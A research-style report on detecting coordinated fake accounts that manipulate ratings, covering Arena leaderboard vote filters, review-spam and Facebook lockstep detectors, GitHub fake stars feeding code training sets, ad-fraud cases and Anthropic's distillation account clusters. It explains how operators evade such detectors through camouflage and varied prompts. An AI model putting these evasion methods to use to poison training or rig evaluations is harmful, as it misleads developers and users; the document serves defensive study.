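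An attacker can avoid triggering the rule by varying their choices, and honest people sometimes abstain for long stretches too. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles, and it has counted the resulting votes since May. People in these sessions came to talk to a model and may skip the vote every time. A rule against repeated abstentions would have to exclude these sessions.

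Min and colleagues' second filter doesn't use voters' identities, so splitting the votes among many accounts doesn't defeat it. It discards any vote for a model whose chance of winning, estimated from past scores, was too low. The strictest setting removed votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning. The two strategies that exploit every battle still raised their targets by 6 and 7 places, compared with about 10 without the filter.

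A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so the filter would never remove a vote between two of Arena's top 50 models. It would also remove few votes elsewhere. If the fitted probabilities are accurate, at most about 4.4% of the votes in Moondra and colleagues' data went against a model with a 70% chance or better.

The filter could also distort a ranking based on honest votes. If one model beats another in 75% of battles, the rule discards the 25% it loses and leaves it with a perfect record. Refitting the scores would then exaggerate the stronger model's lead. An arena could avoid this by using such votes to identify accounts to investigate, instead of automatically deleting the votes.

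### Arena's current checks

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a filter introduced in September 2025 removes votes from people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". The entry describes the problem as arbitrary votes that aren't based on the quality of the answers, which suggests the filter mainly targets careless users like those in the 2024 trial. The changelog, which runs to late October 2026, doesn't name the test the filter uses or give its threshold or error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether it shares the weaknesses of the published test.

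Arena's other main checks apply to prompts. Since July 2025 it has capped the number of conversations it keeps for each of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (less than 4% of votes). Limits on repeated prompts raise an attacker's costs, because a model's answers are easier to recognise when the prompt is familiar. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts the extra cost at about $2.20 per new prompt. The actual cost may be lower, since Min and colleagues' simulated attack still worked on prompts the attacker had not prepared for.

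In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring about careless votes, but it is weak evidence about coordinated ones, because any coordinated votes that pass the filters counted both before and after the change.

In March 2026, Arena made a simpler change to its video comparisons. Previously, a wider community on the chat platform Discord could see them, and several people could vote on the same pair of videos. Now only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. This stops a group from voting together on one comparison, and Arena doesn't have to identify bad voters.

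Arena inserts battles into ordinary chats, which makes it harder to define a normal vote. These battles involve longer and harder prompts, and Arena found that voters in them favour the model on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena corrects the ranking for both biases. A test that compares new votes with old ones would need similar corrections, or it could flag honest voters in these battles as anomalous.

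Outside researchers can't easily check any of this. The public Arena dataset that Moondra and colleagues used has no voter identities, so nobody can use it to test one account's votes against the crowd.

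## Finding accounts that act in concert: methods from review spam

Pooling the votes of several accounts can turn weak evidence into strong evidence, but the investigator needs a reason to group those accounts. Review sites and social networks have dealt with this problem for years. Their detectors usually start from a table of who rated what and when, and look for accounts that repeatedly rate the same items.

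### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose a site has 100,000 items and each account rates 50 of them at random. Two accounts then share 50 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.025 items on average. With the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for rare coincidences, the probability that a pair shares exactly k items is

P(k) = e^(−0.025) × 0.025^k / k!

If the site has 100,000 accounts, they form about 5 billion pairs. The formula predicts an average of about 0.4 pairs that share exactly five items and about 0.002 that share six. An exact calculation, which accounts for nobody rating an item twice, gives 0.26 and 0.0009. A pair that shares six items is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, even if the investigator searched all 5 billion pairs to find it.

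Real people don't choose at random, though. If half of everyone's ratings go to the same 1,000 popular items, more than a million pairs of accounts will share exactly five. A detector has to tell this overlap apart from coordination, usually by looking at timing, the ratings themselves or the size of the group.

### Scoring groups of reviewers

In *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (2012), Mukherjee, Liu and Glance started with 109,518 Amazon reviews of 39,392 products by 53,469 reviewers. They listed the reviewers of each product and used frequent itemset mining, a method for finding things that often occur together, to identify every set of two or more reviewers who had all reviewed the same three or more products. They considered a smaller overlap too likely to be chance. The search returned 7,052 candidate groups, many of them presumably innocent, since plenty of people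 review, for example, an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad.

The next step scores each candidate group on signs of collusion. Three of the measures are:

- **Time window.** If a group's first and last reviews of a product are d days apart, the score is 1 − d/τ, or zero if d is more than τ. With τ set at 30 days, reviews within four days of each other score 0.87.
- **Rating deviation.** This is the gap between the group's average rating and everyone else's, divided by 4, the largest possible gap on a five-star scale. A group that gives five stars to a product that others rate at two scores 0.75.
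- **Content similarity.** This measures how much of their wording the group's reviews of a product share.

Each measure uses the group's most suspicious product. This helps catch a group that colluded only occasionally, but it also penalises honest reviewers who have reviewed many of the same products, since they are likely to have reviewed at least one of them at about the same time.

The ranking method, GSRank, also uses the links between groups. If two groups share members and one looks like spam, GSRank rates the other as more suspicious. Mukherjee and colleagues report that GSRank outperformed several standard machine-learning methods.

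To get labels for testing the method, the researchers had eight employees of two online shopping companies judge 2,431 of the groups over about eight weeks. The judges' agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This surprised the researchers, because people find it very hard to recognise a single fake review. In one group, three reviewers gave five stars to the same three products within four days and reviewed nothing else. Each reviewer looked genuine alone, and five of their nine reviews had only "helpful" votes.

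However, the judges had received a list of warning signs that included reviews posted close together, which the algorithm also measures. Their agreement shows that people can apply such signs consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the reviews were fake.

### Lockstep behaviour at Facebook

Facebook's main concern was fake Likes for Pages, the profiles of businesses and other organisations. Each account can Like a Page only once, so a seller of Likes needs many accounts and tends to reuse them for different customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group as at least n accounts that all Liked the same m or more Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a window of length 2Δt. Each Page has its own window, so a seller can't avoid detection by waiting a few months between customers. A looser version requires each account to match on only a fraction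 ρ of the Pages.

Finding all such groups exactly would take far too long on a large site, so CopyCatch picks a Like at random and gathers other accounts that Liked the same Page at about the same time. It then finds the Pages these accounts have most in common, adjusts the time windows, updates the list of accounts and repeats. Facebook could run thousands of these searches in parallel, and the researchers tested the method on up to 10.4 billion Likes.

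They also calculated how much the rule would restrict a simple attack. Suppose an operator with N accounts and M customers handles the Pages one at a time, using as many accounts as possible on each. The number of Likes the operator can add at once without forming a suspicious group is

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1).

With n = 20, m = 5, 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages, this comes to 5,824 Likes instead of 100,000. Facebook kept its real settings secret.

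This calculation probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. It assumes that CopyCatch finds every group that meets the definition. In a test with artificial data, however, a single run missed many accounts in groups right at the size threshold, though it caught nearly all accounts in larger groups. A more careful operator could also add more Likes than the formula allows. Finding the true maximum was an open mathematical problem when Beutel and colleagues wrote, and the best general bound was uninformative for groups of realistic size.

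Facebook used CopyCatch regularly. In February 2013, its staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had flagged and found that all 22 involved deceptive Likes, although the sample is too small to rule out that one flagged group in eight was innocent. Only five of the groups came from fake accounts. The other 17 came from malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen passwords or social engineering, so many of the accounts belonged to real people, and an identity check at sign-up would not have stopped those accounts.

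### Repeated actions

CopyCatch works for actions that an account can take only once per target. Cao, Yang and colleagues built SynchroTrap to handle repeated actions too, such as logins, in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014). It records each action as a user, a time and a "constraint object", something an operator has trouble varying. For logins and photo uploads, the object is the IP address. For Page Likes, app installations and Instagram follows, it is the target.

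Two actions match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. SynchroTrap then measures the similarity of two accounts as

matched actions / (actions by A + actions by B − matched actions).

If one account installs ten apps, another installs twelve, and eight of the installations match, their similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. The system links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a group. Two dissimilar accounts can therefore end up in the same group if a chain of similar accounts connects them.

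In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving over 2 million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked random samples from each of the five applications and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts in each. Facebook's other detectors had missed most of the accounts SynchroTrap found, including 76% of those it caught for Page Likes.

Part of this precision came from discarding every group below 200 accounts. Facebook could ignore small groups because it was looking for large campaigns among hundreds of millions of users. The same rule would discard every group in a dataset like Anthropic HH, which has only 143 contributors. It could also miss an arena campaign run through fewer than 200 very active accounts.

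Cao and colleagues do not report recall. Nobody had a full list of the malicious accounts, so the study can't show how many SynchroTrap missed.

### Dense blocks and camouflage

An operator's accounts can look less alike if they also engage in ordinary activity. If two accounts have rated the same 20 items at the same times and done nothing else, SynchroTrap's formula gives a similarity of 1. If each then rates 80 more items, with none in common, the similarity drops to 20/180, or 0.11.

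FRAUDAR, from Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, avoids this problem by scoring a set of accounts and items together. Draw an edge between an account and an item whenever the account has rated the item. For a set S of accounts and items, the score is

g(S) = f(S) / |S|,

where |S| is the number of accounts and items in the set. The numerator f(S) adds up a suspicion weight for each of them and for each edge between them. In the simplest version, edges count 1 and nothing else counts, so g is the number of ratings inside the set divided by its size.

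Suppose 100 accounts all rate the same 50 items. The score of this set is its 5,000 ratings divided by its 150 accounts and items, or 33.3. If each account also rates 1,000 popular items as camouflage, the score stays at 33.3 because those items are outside the set. Hooi and colleagues call this camouflage resistance, meaning that the accounts can't lower the set's score however much activity they add elsewhere.

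FRAUDAR looks for a high-scoring set by starting with the whole table and repeatedly removing the account or item that contributes least. It then returns the best set it passed through, which always scores at least half as much as the best possible set. This is because every member of the best possible set must contribute at least that set's score, g*, or removing that member would raise the score. When the algorithm first removes a member of this set, that member still contributes at least g*. It also has the smallest contribution, so everything else remaining contributes at least g* too. Adding up the contributions counts each edge twice, so the score just before the removal is at least g*/2.

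The guarantee concerns density, which is only indirectly related to fraud. A fan club can form a dense block, and a small group of fake accounts may not form one that stands out. In the earlier example, with 100,000 accounts rating 50 items each, the whole table has 5 million ratings and scores 25. A group of 100 accounts rating the same 50 items scores higher, but a group of 30 scores only 1,500/80, or 18.8, so FRAUDAR would rank the whole table above it. Different weights could change this, but they would have to reflect something that distinguishes the group from everyone else.

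On a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follower links, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts in which 68% of the possible links existed. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Algorithm Detects Online Fraudsters*, the researchers labelled 57% of the followers in the block and 40% of the accounts they followed as fraudulent, against 12% and 25% in control groups. This difference is clear but much weaker than the results from Facebook. The researchers based their labels on what outsiders could see on Twitter, while Facebook's staff could investigate accounts internally. FRAUDAR was a research project, and the team released its code hoping platforms would use it.

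### Paid reviewers with genuine histories

Camouflage is harder to counter when the ordinary activity is real. In *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media*, Dutta and Chakraborty (2020) survey services that sell followers, likes and reviews. Some charge money, while others let members earn credits by promoting each other. Many of the accounts belong to ordinary people who mix paid activity with their own. Dutta and Chakraborty describe these accounts as showing no synchrony, which would defeat a detector that relies on narrow time windows. Their description seems too strong as a general rule, because sellers often promise delivery by a deadline, and the Facebook systems caught many groups that met such deadlines.

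*Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2017) examines "elite Sybil" accounts, which mix ordinary and paid reviews, on Dianping, a Chinese site for reviews of restaurants and other businesses. One organisation paid $0.30 for a review from a new account and $5.98 for one from an account with five- or six-star status. For more than 80% of the elite Sybil accounts, only about a fifth of their reviews were fake. Dianping's filter had caught less than 33.7% of the fake reviews.

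The study covered 10.5 million reviews by 3.6 million users and looked for these accounts in three stages:

1. It linked users who had given the same store one star, or five stars, at around the same time. It then grouped users with many such matches and trained a classifier to separate Sybil groups from innocent ones. This found 566 Sybil groups, mostly made up of less careful accounts.
2. For each store that a group had promoted, it estimated when the campaign began and ended.
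3. It searched the remaining users for people whose reviews repeatedly fell within these campaign periods.

The final score for user u is

f(u) = Σ ρ × N,

summed over the Sybil groups. N is the number of reviews that u posted during a group's campaigns, with busier campaigns counting more. The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and rises as N exceeds the group's average. Genuine reviews elsewhere don't reduce the score, so an account can't dilute its paid work.

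The score also counts some honest reviews. A campaign lasted 68 days on average, or 13% of the study period, and 5.5% of the restaurants had one. If each of those restaurants had a single campaign, an honest person who reviewed 100 restaurants at random would post about 0.7 reviews during campaigns. One such review is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer was paid, and the method depends on paid reviewers taking several jobs.

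The method flagged 12,292 elite accounts. Manual checks confirmed 93.8% of the 1,000 with the highest scores and 90.7% of a random 1,000. These figures are probably too high, because the checkers looked for involvement in many campaigns, which is also what the score measures. The researchers also started their data collection with four stores they already knew had bought reviews, so the sample may contain more fraud than Dianping as a whole.

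They also tested whether watching known elite accounts could reveal a campaign early. An alert went off when these accounts posted more than seven reviews of one store within a week. This caught 57% of campaigns using only the first quarter of each, about 17 days on average. However, the researchers had identified the accounts partly from these same campaigns, so the alerts would probably work less well on new campaigns.

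This method relies on careless accounts to reveal when a campaign took place, which an investigator must know before looking for careful accounts that joined in. If an operator used only careful accounts, the first stage might find nothing.

### Fake stars and code for training

GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, lets users give a star to a repository (a project's collection of files). A developer who trains a model on public code may use stars to choose repositories, assuming that popular code is better. Anyone who can buy stars can then influence what the model learns.

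He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for bought stars with a tool called StarScout. The version they published in 2026 covers July 2019 to December 2024 and about 326 million stars. StarScout looks for accounts that star a single repository and then do almost nothing else. It also looks for CopyCatch's lockstep pattern, with groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository gets at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days.

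StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars using the two patterns, 4.93 million of them through lockstep. Many belonged to popular repositories that probably hadn't bought any, since fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. StarScout therefore kept only repositories with an obvious spike: more than 50 suspected fake stars in one month, making up over half of that month's stars, and over 10% of all the repository's stars. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

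He and colleagues tested StarScout on a known malware campaign and found 81% of its repositories and 76% of its accounts. Precision was harder to measure, so they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts no longer existed on GitHub:

| | Random sample | Before the spike filter | After the spike filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories deleted | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Accounts deleted | 4% | 19% | 57% |

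The filter clearly helped. Deletion doesn't prove that a repository had fake stars, because GitHub also removes malware and pirated software. Most of the deleted repositories seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The lower figure for accounts could mean that StarScout is less accurate for them or that GitHub removes them less often.

Sellers usually offer at least 50 stars at a time, so one purchase could get a repository past a training filter that requires 50. Of the repositories that received at least 50 stars in July 2024, one in six had a suspected campaign. Most campaign repositories were active for less than ten days, so whether a developer collected them would depend on when it copied the code. Some lasted longer, and among the surviving repositories that the researchers examined, AI projects were the largest category after spam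 and malware.

Fake stars were poor advertising. They attracted a few real stars for up to two months and were associated with fewer real stars after that. This wouldn't matter to someone trying to get code into a training set, because the filter would count the fake stars too.

A developer can defend against this without GitHub's help, because the account, repository and time of each star are public. He et al. warn that their evidence isn't enough to punish anyone, partly because only GitHub can see IP addresses. But a developer can ignore suspicious stars without accusing anyone, and wrongly ignoring some means losing only a little useful code.

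### Adapting the methods to arenas and annotators

Arena voters are much harder to group this way. Visitors write their own prompts, so two accounts rarely judge the same answers. Treating each pair of models as an item doesn't help, because the site chooses the pairs. About 300 models form 44,850 pairs, so if the site chose evenly, two accounts with 50 battles each would share about 0.06 pairs on average, whether or not they were working together. Treating each model as an item produces too much overlap, because two honest accounts that each vote for 50 different models would have about eight in common.

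Sellers of Likes and reviews also serve many customers, so their accounts share many targets. An operator promoting one model has only one target, which is too few for CopyCatch or GSRank. Some of the operator's accounts may never be shown that model. If the arena shows all 300 models equally often, only about 28% of accounts with 50 battles would see it. Detection becomes more feasible if the operator reuses accounts for successive models from the same company, because a detector could then look for accounts that return at each release and favour that company's model.

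Arena's video comparisons were an exception while several people could still vote on the same pair, because the usual methods would have revealed accounts voting in lockstep.

For ordinary battles, a detector has to group accounts by timing and prompts. SynchroTrap's approach is the easiest to adapt, because its constraint object could be a cluster of similar prompts. Two votes would match if the accounts used nearly the same prompt within an hour of each other. But honest people also copy test prompts from each other, and an operator can use a language model to vary the prompts.

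Timing alone is also weak evidence of coordination. Suppose 100,000 accounts are each active in ten different hours of a week. If they chose those hours at random from the whole week, on average fewer than one pair would share eight or more. If they chose only from the hours between 6 and 10 in the evening, about 2.7 million pairs would. A detector would need to compare accounts with others in the same time zone and allow for bursts of honest activity when a company releases a new model.

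Vote direction is the third clue. It is most useful if the investigator saves it for last, because the pooled votes then provide separate evidence about a group already defined by timing and prompts. This way of combining the methods is my own suggestion, and it needs testing on real arena logs with known coordinated groups.

Ratings inside a chatbot have the same problem as arena votes, since people rate answers to their own prompts. Paid annotation is more promising, especially when several people judge the same answers. A group of 143 contributors forms only about 10,000 pairs instead of 5 billion, so a detector can act on a much smaller coincidence without raising too many false alarms. If annotators choose their own tasks, a group could be revealed by its members repeatedly choosing the same batches at the same times. But when a vendor assigns the batches, this overlap only reflects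 the vendor's schedule, so the detector has to compare annotators by their answers and mistakes.

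## Linking accounts by shared devices, networks and payments: methods from ad fraud

Accounts that never rate the same thing may still share a device, a network address or a bank account. Advertising companies have looked for such links for about two decades, because websites earn money when visitors see or click ads, and a site's owner can fake the visitors. The industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for ad views and clicks that don't come from real, interested people.

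### Simple and sophisticated invalid traffic

The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), a standard for companies that measure advertising audiences, divides invalid traffic into two categories. Companies can find general invalid traffic with lists and routine checks. It includes visits from known data centres and from search-engine crawlers that identify themselves. Finding sophisticated invalid traffic requires advanced analysis, several sources of evidence or human investigators. This category includes traffic from hijacked home computers, bots that pass for people, and click farms, where an organiser directs real people to click.

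Accredited companies must filter out general invalid traffic, and the Council strongly encourages them to look for sophisticated invalid traffic too. Someone trying to influence a model would rarely use bots that identify themselves as bots, so most of the accounts that matter to an AI developer would fall into the sophisticated category.

Two of the standard's rules would also make sense for AI training signals. Companies may wait before removing sophisticated traffic they detect, so that fraudsters can't work out what gave them away. An arena could likewise accept a suspicious vote and leave it out of the ranking later. Companies must also try to retain genuine activity from an infected machine, since its owner may be using it at the same time.

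### Websites with the same visitors

If one machine clicks on one site's ads all day, the advertising network soon notices. Dishonest site owners can avoid this by pooling their machines, so that each machine makes a few visits to every site in the group. Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2007), in *DETECTIVES*, looked for such groups by finding sites that shared visitor IP addresses. They scored each pair of sites by dividing the number of addresses seen at both by the number seen at either, the same kind of ratio that SynchroTrap later used for accounts. A site in their data typically had visitors from about 25,000 addresses a day. Two such sites with 5,000 shared addresses would score 5,000/45,000, or about 0.11.

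The researchers analysed 54 million log entries from Fastclick, an advertising network. About 1% of pairs of sites had an overlap score of 0.01 or higher when the researchers ignored addresses seen on 1,000 or more sites, but only 0.02% did when they ignored addresses seen on ten or more. Most of the overlap therefore came from widely shared addresses, such as those of offices and internet providers that put many users behind one address.

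The stricter limit also hid the largest group of fraudsters. It left 81 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.1, some of which formed five groups of three sites. With a limit of 40 sites and a minimum similarity of 0.5, the search found 406 pairs, which formed a single group of 29 sites in which every pair was similar. The machines behind this group had presumably visited too many sites to pass the stricter limit, so a rule that discards common links can miss the largest operators.

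Metwally and colleagues found strong evidence of fraud for more than 93% of the sites they flagged. In most groups, all the sites had joined Fastclick around the same date. In the two largest, the records showed visitors arriving from pages that didn't carry Fastclick's ads. This evidence is fairly convincing because it doesn't depend on the overlap the search measured. However, the 680 flagged sites reported in the paper are actually 680 pairs of similar sites. Based on the paper's description of the groups, those pairs could involve at most about 300 sites.

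Large groups can also be hard to find because any two of their sites share only a small fraction of their visiting machines. Metwally and colleagues calculated that in a group of Q owners, each site can receive visits from √Q + 1 times as many machines as its owner controls while the similarity between every pair of sites stays below 1/√Q. For 100 owners, that means 11 times as many machines and a similarity below 0.1. They argue that such a group would still stand out from legitimate sites, but their own search ignored pairs with a similarity below 0.1.

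### Giving rare links more weight

Instead of discarding common links, a detector can give each link a weight, such as

w = ln(N / k),

where N is the number of accounts and k is the number that have the shared feature. Search engines have long used the same formula to give rare words more weight. Among 100,000 accounts, a device used by four gets a weight of 10.1, while a university network used by 5,000 gets 3.0. The detector adds up the weights for each pair of accounts, links the pairs above a threshold and looks for groups among them.

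Adding the weights assumes the links are independent, which they often aren't. Two students in the same hall share a network, a city and a time zone, so the detector would count one coincidence three times.

Weighting doesn't solve the problem of very large operators either. If someone runs 5,000 accounts from one address, the formula scores that address as no more suspicious than the university's. The detector needs outside information about the address, such as whether it belongs to a university or a rented server.

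### When fake visitors mislead a model

Ad companies can also recognise a browser across sites by storing a cookie, a small identifying file, on the user's computer. *Using Co-Visitation Networks For Detecting Large Scale Online Display Advertising Exchange Fraud* (Stitelman, Perlich and colleagues, 2013) describes how Media6Degrees, a targeted advertising company, used cookies to find sites with fake traffic.

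The company trained models to predict which people would respond to an advertiser. Within about two weeks, a measure of the models' performance more than doubled. The company found that something was sending the same browsers through many obscure, unrelated sites. It suspected that these browsers also visited pages that advertisers treated as a sign of interest, and later confirmed this on some sites. The models had learned to treat visitors to the obscure sites as good customers. When the company removed those sites from the data, the measure returned to normal. An AI developer could face the same problem, because fake contributions can make a model look better on the developer's own measures.

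To find such sites, the company calculated

overlap(x, y) = |V_x ∩ V_y| / |V_x|,

where V_x is the set of browsers seen on site x. This is the share of x's visitors who also went to y. Counting shared visitors without dividing by the size of the audience would link nearly all popular sites. Of the browsers seen on the New York Times site, 55% also visited YouTube, and no other site reached 50%. For hiphophavoc.com, an obscure music site, 167 other sites did, including ones about men's health, cars and babies.

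The company flagged any site that shared at least half of its visitors with each of more than five other sites. By early 2012, about 1,500 sites met this condition. On average, a flagged site shared at least half of its visitors with each of 150 other sites.

Stitelman and colleagues had no list of sites known to be fraudulent, so they checked the threshold by asking experienced advertising staff, looking at 56 reputable sites and fitting a statistical model to the number of neighbours each site had. All three methods supported a threshold of about five neighbours, but the reputable sites and the model imply different error rates. Three of the 56 reputable sites, or 5%, crossed the threshold because they shared visitors with sites that had the same owner or similar content. The model placed about 4% of all sites in the two groups with the most neighbours. If 5% of the rest also crossed the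 threshold, more than half of the flagged sites would be innocent. The model suggests that the innocent share is closer to 15%. The lower figure is more plausible, because many innocent sites with only a few neighbours would have pulled the average among flagged sites well below 150 neighbours.

Blocking the flagged sites wasn't enough because new ones kept appearing. The company therefore also put any browser that visited a flagged site in what it called the "penalty box", ignoring everything the browser did until it had stayed away from flagged sites for a set time, such as ten minutes. After that, the person's genuine browsing counted again.

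In February 2013, the security company spider.io uncovered a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent visitors to at least 202 sites. Media6Degrees had already flagged most of those sites. This overlap wasn't an independent test of Media6Degrees's detection system, because the two companies were partners and the system had helped spider.io find the botnet. Another advertising company, Zemanta (2017), later used the same approach.

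### The evidence against Methbot

Methbot was an ad fraud scheme that ran from September 2014 to December 2016. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York), Aleksandr Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres and programmed them to load ads on blank pages falsely identified as pages from more than 6,000 real sites. The bots simulated mouse movements, stopped videos midway and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Advertisers and other companies lost more than $7 million.

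Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 IP addresses and registered them under the names of American internet providers, so that the servers looked like home computers. (The same office's earlier announcement, *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*, gives 650,000.) The higher figure works out to about 380 addresses per server. An arena that treated each IP address as one user, as Chiang and colleagues did in their search for anomalies, could have counted these 2,000 servers as 765,000 users.

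The prosecutors' announcements describe the evidence that proved the case but not how anyone first noticed the scheme. The trial established that Zhukov's company rented the servers, and that Zhukov leased the addresses and falsified their registrations. It also covered the company's contracts with other advertising networks and a conversation in which Zhukov boasted of being the "king of fraud". The money went through bank accounts in six countries. The Record's *"King of fraud" sentenced to 10 years in prison* reports that the FBI worked with Google and 20 technology and security companies to dismantle the operation.

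The bots imitated people and their IP addresses looked unrelated, but the servers, leases and payments could all be traced to Zhukov. Much of that evidence was probably in the records of hosting companies, address registries and banks, which an AI developer usually can't search.

### How commercial filters miss known bots

Commercial filters sometimes miss much simpler bots. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025, examined three collections of web visits by bots that crawled for harmless purposes, such as research and security checks. Adalytics knew that every visit came from a bot, so it could count the visits that the filters missed.

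Adalytics found that a tool from Integral Ad Science, a company that checks ad traffic, labelled 17% of visits by self-declared bots as valid human traffic, and 77% of visits by bots that didn't declare themselves. PPC Land quotes Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, suggesting that self-declared bots should be easy to recognise. Adalytics also found ads reaching bots that a filter had correctly identified.

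A competing company rejected the report in DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report*. DoubleVerify, which says its evidence helped convict Zhukov, argued that advertisers don't pay for these views because it removes them from the bill afterwards. It had reviewed the report's 115 examples:

- 62 had no DoubleVerify tags, so its tools had never checked them.
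- 10 were too old for it to have kept the data.
- It had correctly identified the bots in the other 43.

DoubleVerify also pointed out that more than 90% of the examples involved URLScan, a security scanner that doesn't identify itself as a bot. The Media Rating Council sided with the verification companies, saying that Adalytics had failed to understand how brands filter ads served to bots, according to MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report* (2025).

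These replies weaken the claim that advertisers wasted their money, although Adalytics says, based on logs and invoices, that some companies appear to have charged for ads shown to bots. DoubleVerify reviewed only its own tools, so its findings don't apply to the figures for Integral Ad Science. Those figures come from a few bots and may not represent the filter's general performance. The filter still did surprisingly poorly against self-declared bots, which industry sources told AdExchanger are among the easiest invalid traffic to spot.

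An AI developer could copy Adalytics' method by running its own test accounts and counting how many its detector finds. This would directly measure recall for those kinds of accounts, which the studies of Facebook and Media6Degrees couldn't do. But while an advertising company can correct a bill later, an AI developer needs to remove bad ratings before training, because removing their influence from a finished model may require retraining it.

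### Account clusters at Anthropic

AI companies already link accounts to detect distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The accounts extracted Claude's outputs and did not influence its training, so the case shows that an AI company can link accounts, but not whether it could catch people manipulating its ratings.

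Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account, so the accounts left plenty of evidence. But it used several types of account, which made the connection between them harder to see.

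The companies got some of their access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Links between such accounts identify the reseller but not who wrote each prompt. If those customers also rated Claude's answers, treating the accounts as one operator would merge the opinions of many independent people.

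Anthropic responded with tools that detect distillation and coordinated accounts, and shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most often. Anthropic doesn't report how many innocent accounts it flagged or how many fraudulent ones it may have missed. According to Just Security, OpenAI described similar activity to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

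### Does shared funding prove shared control?

On a public blockchain, anyone can see which accounts have paid each other. Xiong, Li and colleagues used these records in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026) to study ratings of AI agents on ERC-8004, a protocol that gives agents public identities and lets others review them. Posting a rating cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains studied. The protocol stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another wallet.

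A new wallet usually needs money before it can pay these fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet, who first funded that funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source:

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no valid ratings after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
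| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The paper describes the flagged reviewers as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour, but shared funding doesn't prove this. Many people buy cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to their own wallet, which makes the exchange their first funder. The paper's stated rule excludes only smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary wallets. Suppose 70% of the Ethereum reviewers were independent people who had each used one of ten large exchanges. Each exchange would have funded about 43 of them, and the rule would flag all 433.

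The study needs a null model to rule this out. It could apply the same rule to random wallets of a similar age that had never posted a rating. If the rule also linked 70% of those wallets, the Ethereum figure would be weak evidence of coordination. Giving less weight to sources that had funded many thousands of wallets across the blockchain would also help.

The reviewers' behaviour provides better evidence in some cases. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Nearly three quarters of these ratings were 70. On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. One operator almost certainly controlled these 80 wallets. However, a smart contract had funded them, so the rule used to calculate the 90.6% figure would have excluded this link.

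Even when one person controls several accounts, they may not be using them to promote anything. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed it on Base. Some of the flagged reviewers could be automated services that assess many agents, especially on Base, where many ratings concern risk.

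Shared funding is therefore a good reason to examine accounts together. A test that pools their votes or ratings needs a basis for grouping the accounts that is independent of those votes or ratings, and shared funding provides one. But it isn't enough to justify removing the accounts.

### Which training signals leave enough traces

These methods should work best for products that require a login. A company that runs a chatbot can compare accounts by email address, device and network, and paid accounts by payment details too. Free accounts are harder to link because they have no payment records. Anthropic would have to compare accounts before it de-links ratings from them, and could then label each rating with its account's group.

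Payment records are also well suited to linking paid annotators' accounts, because an operator who runs fifty accounts has to collect the money for all of them. Sharing a bank account is stronger evidence of a link than working in the same office, because it is rarer. Payment records are less useful against real people who collude but are paid separately.

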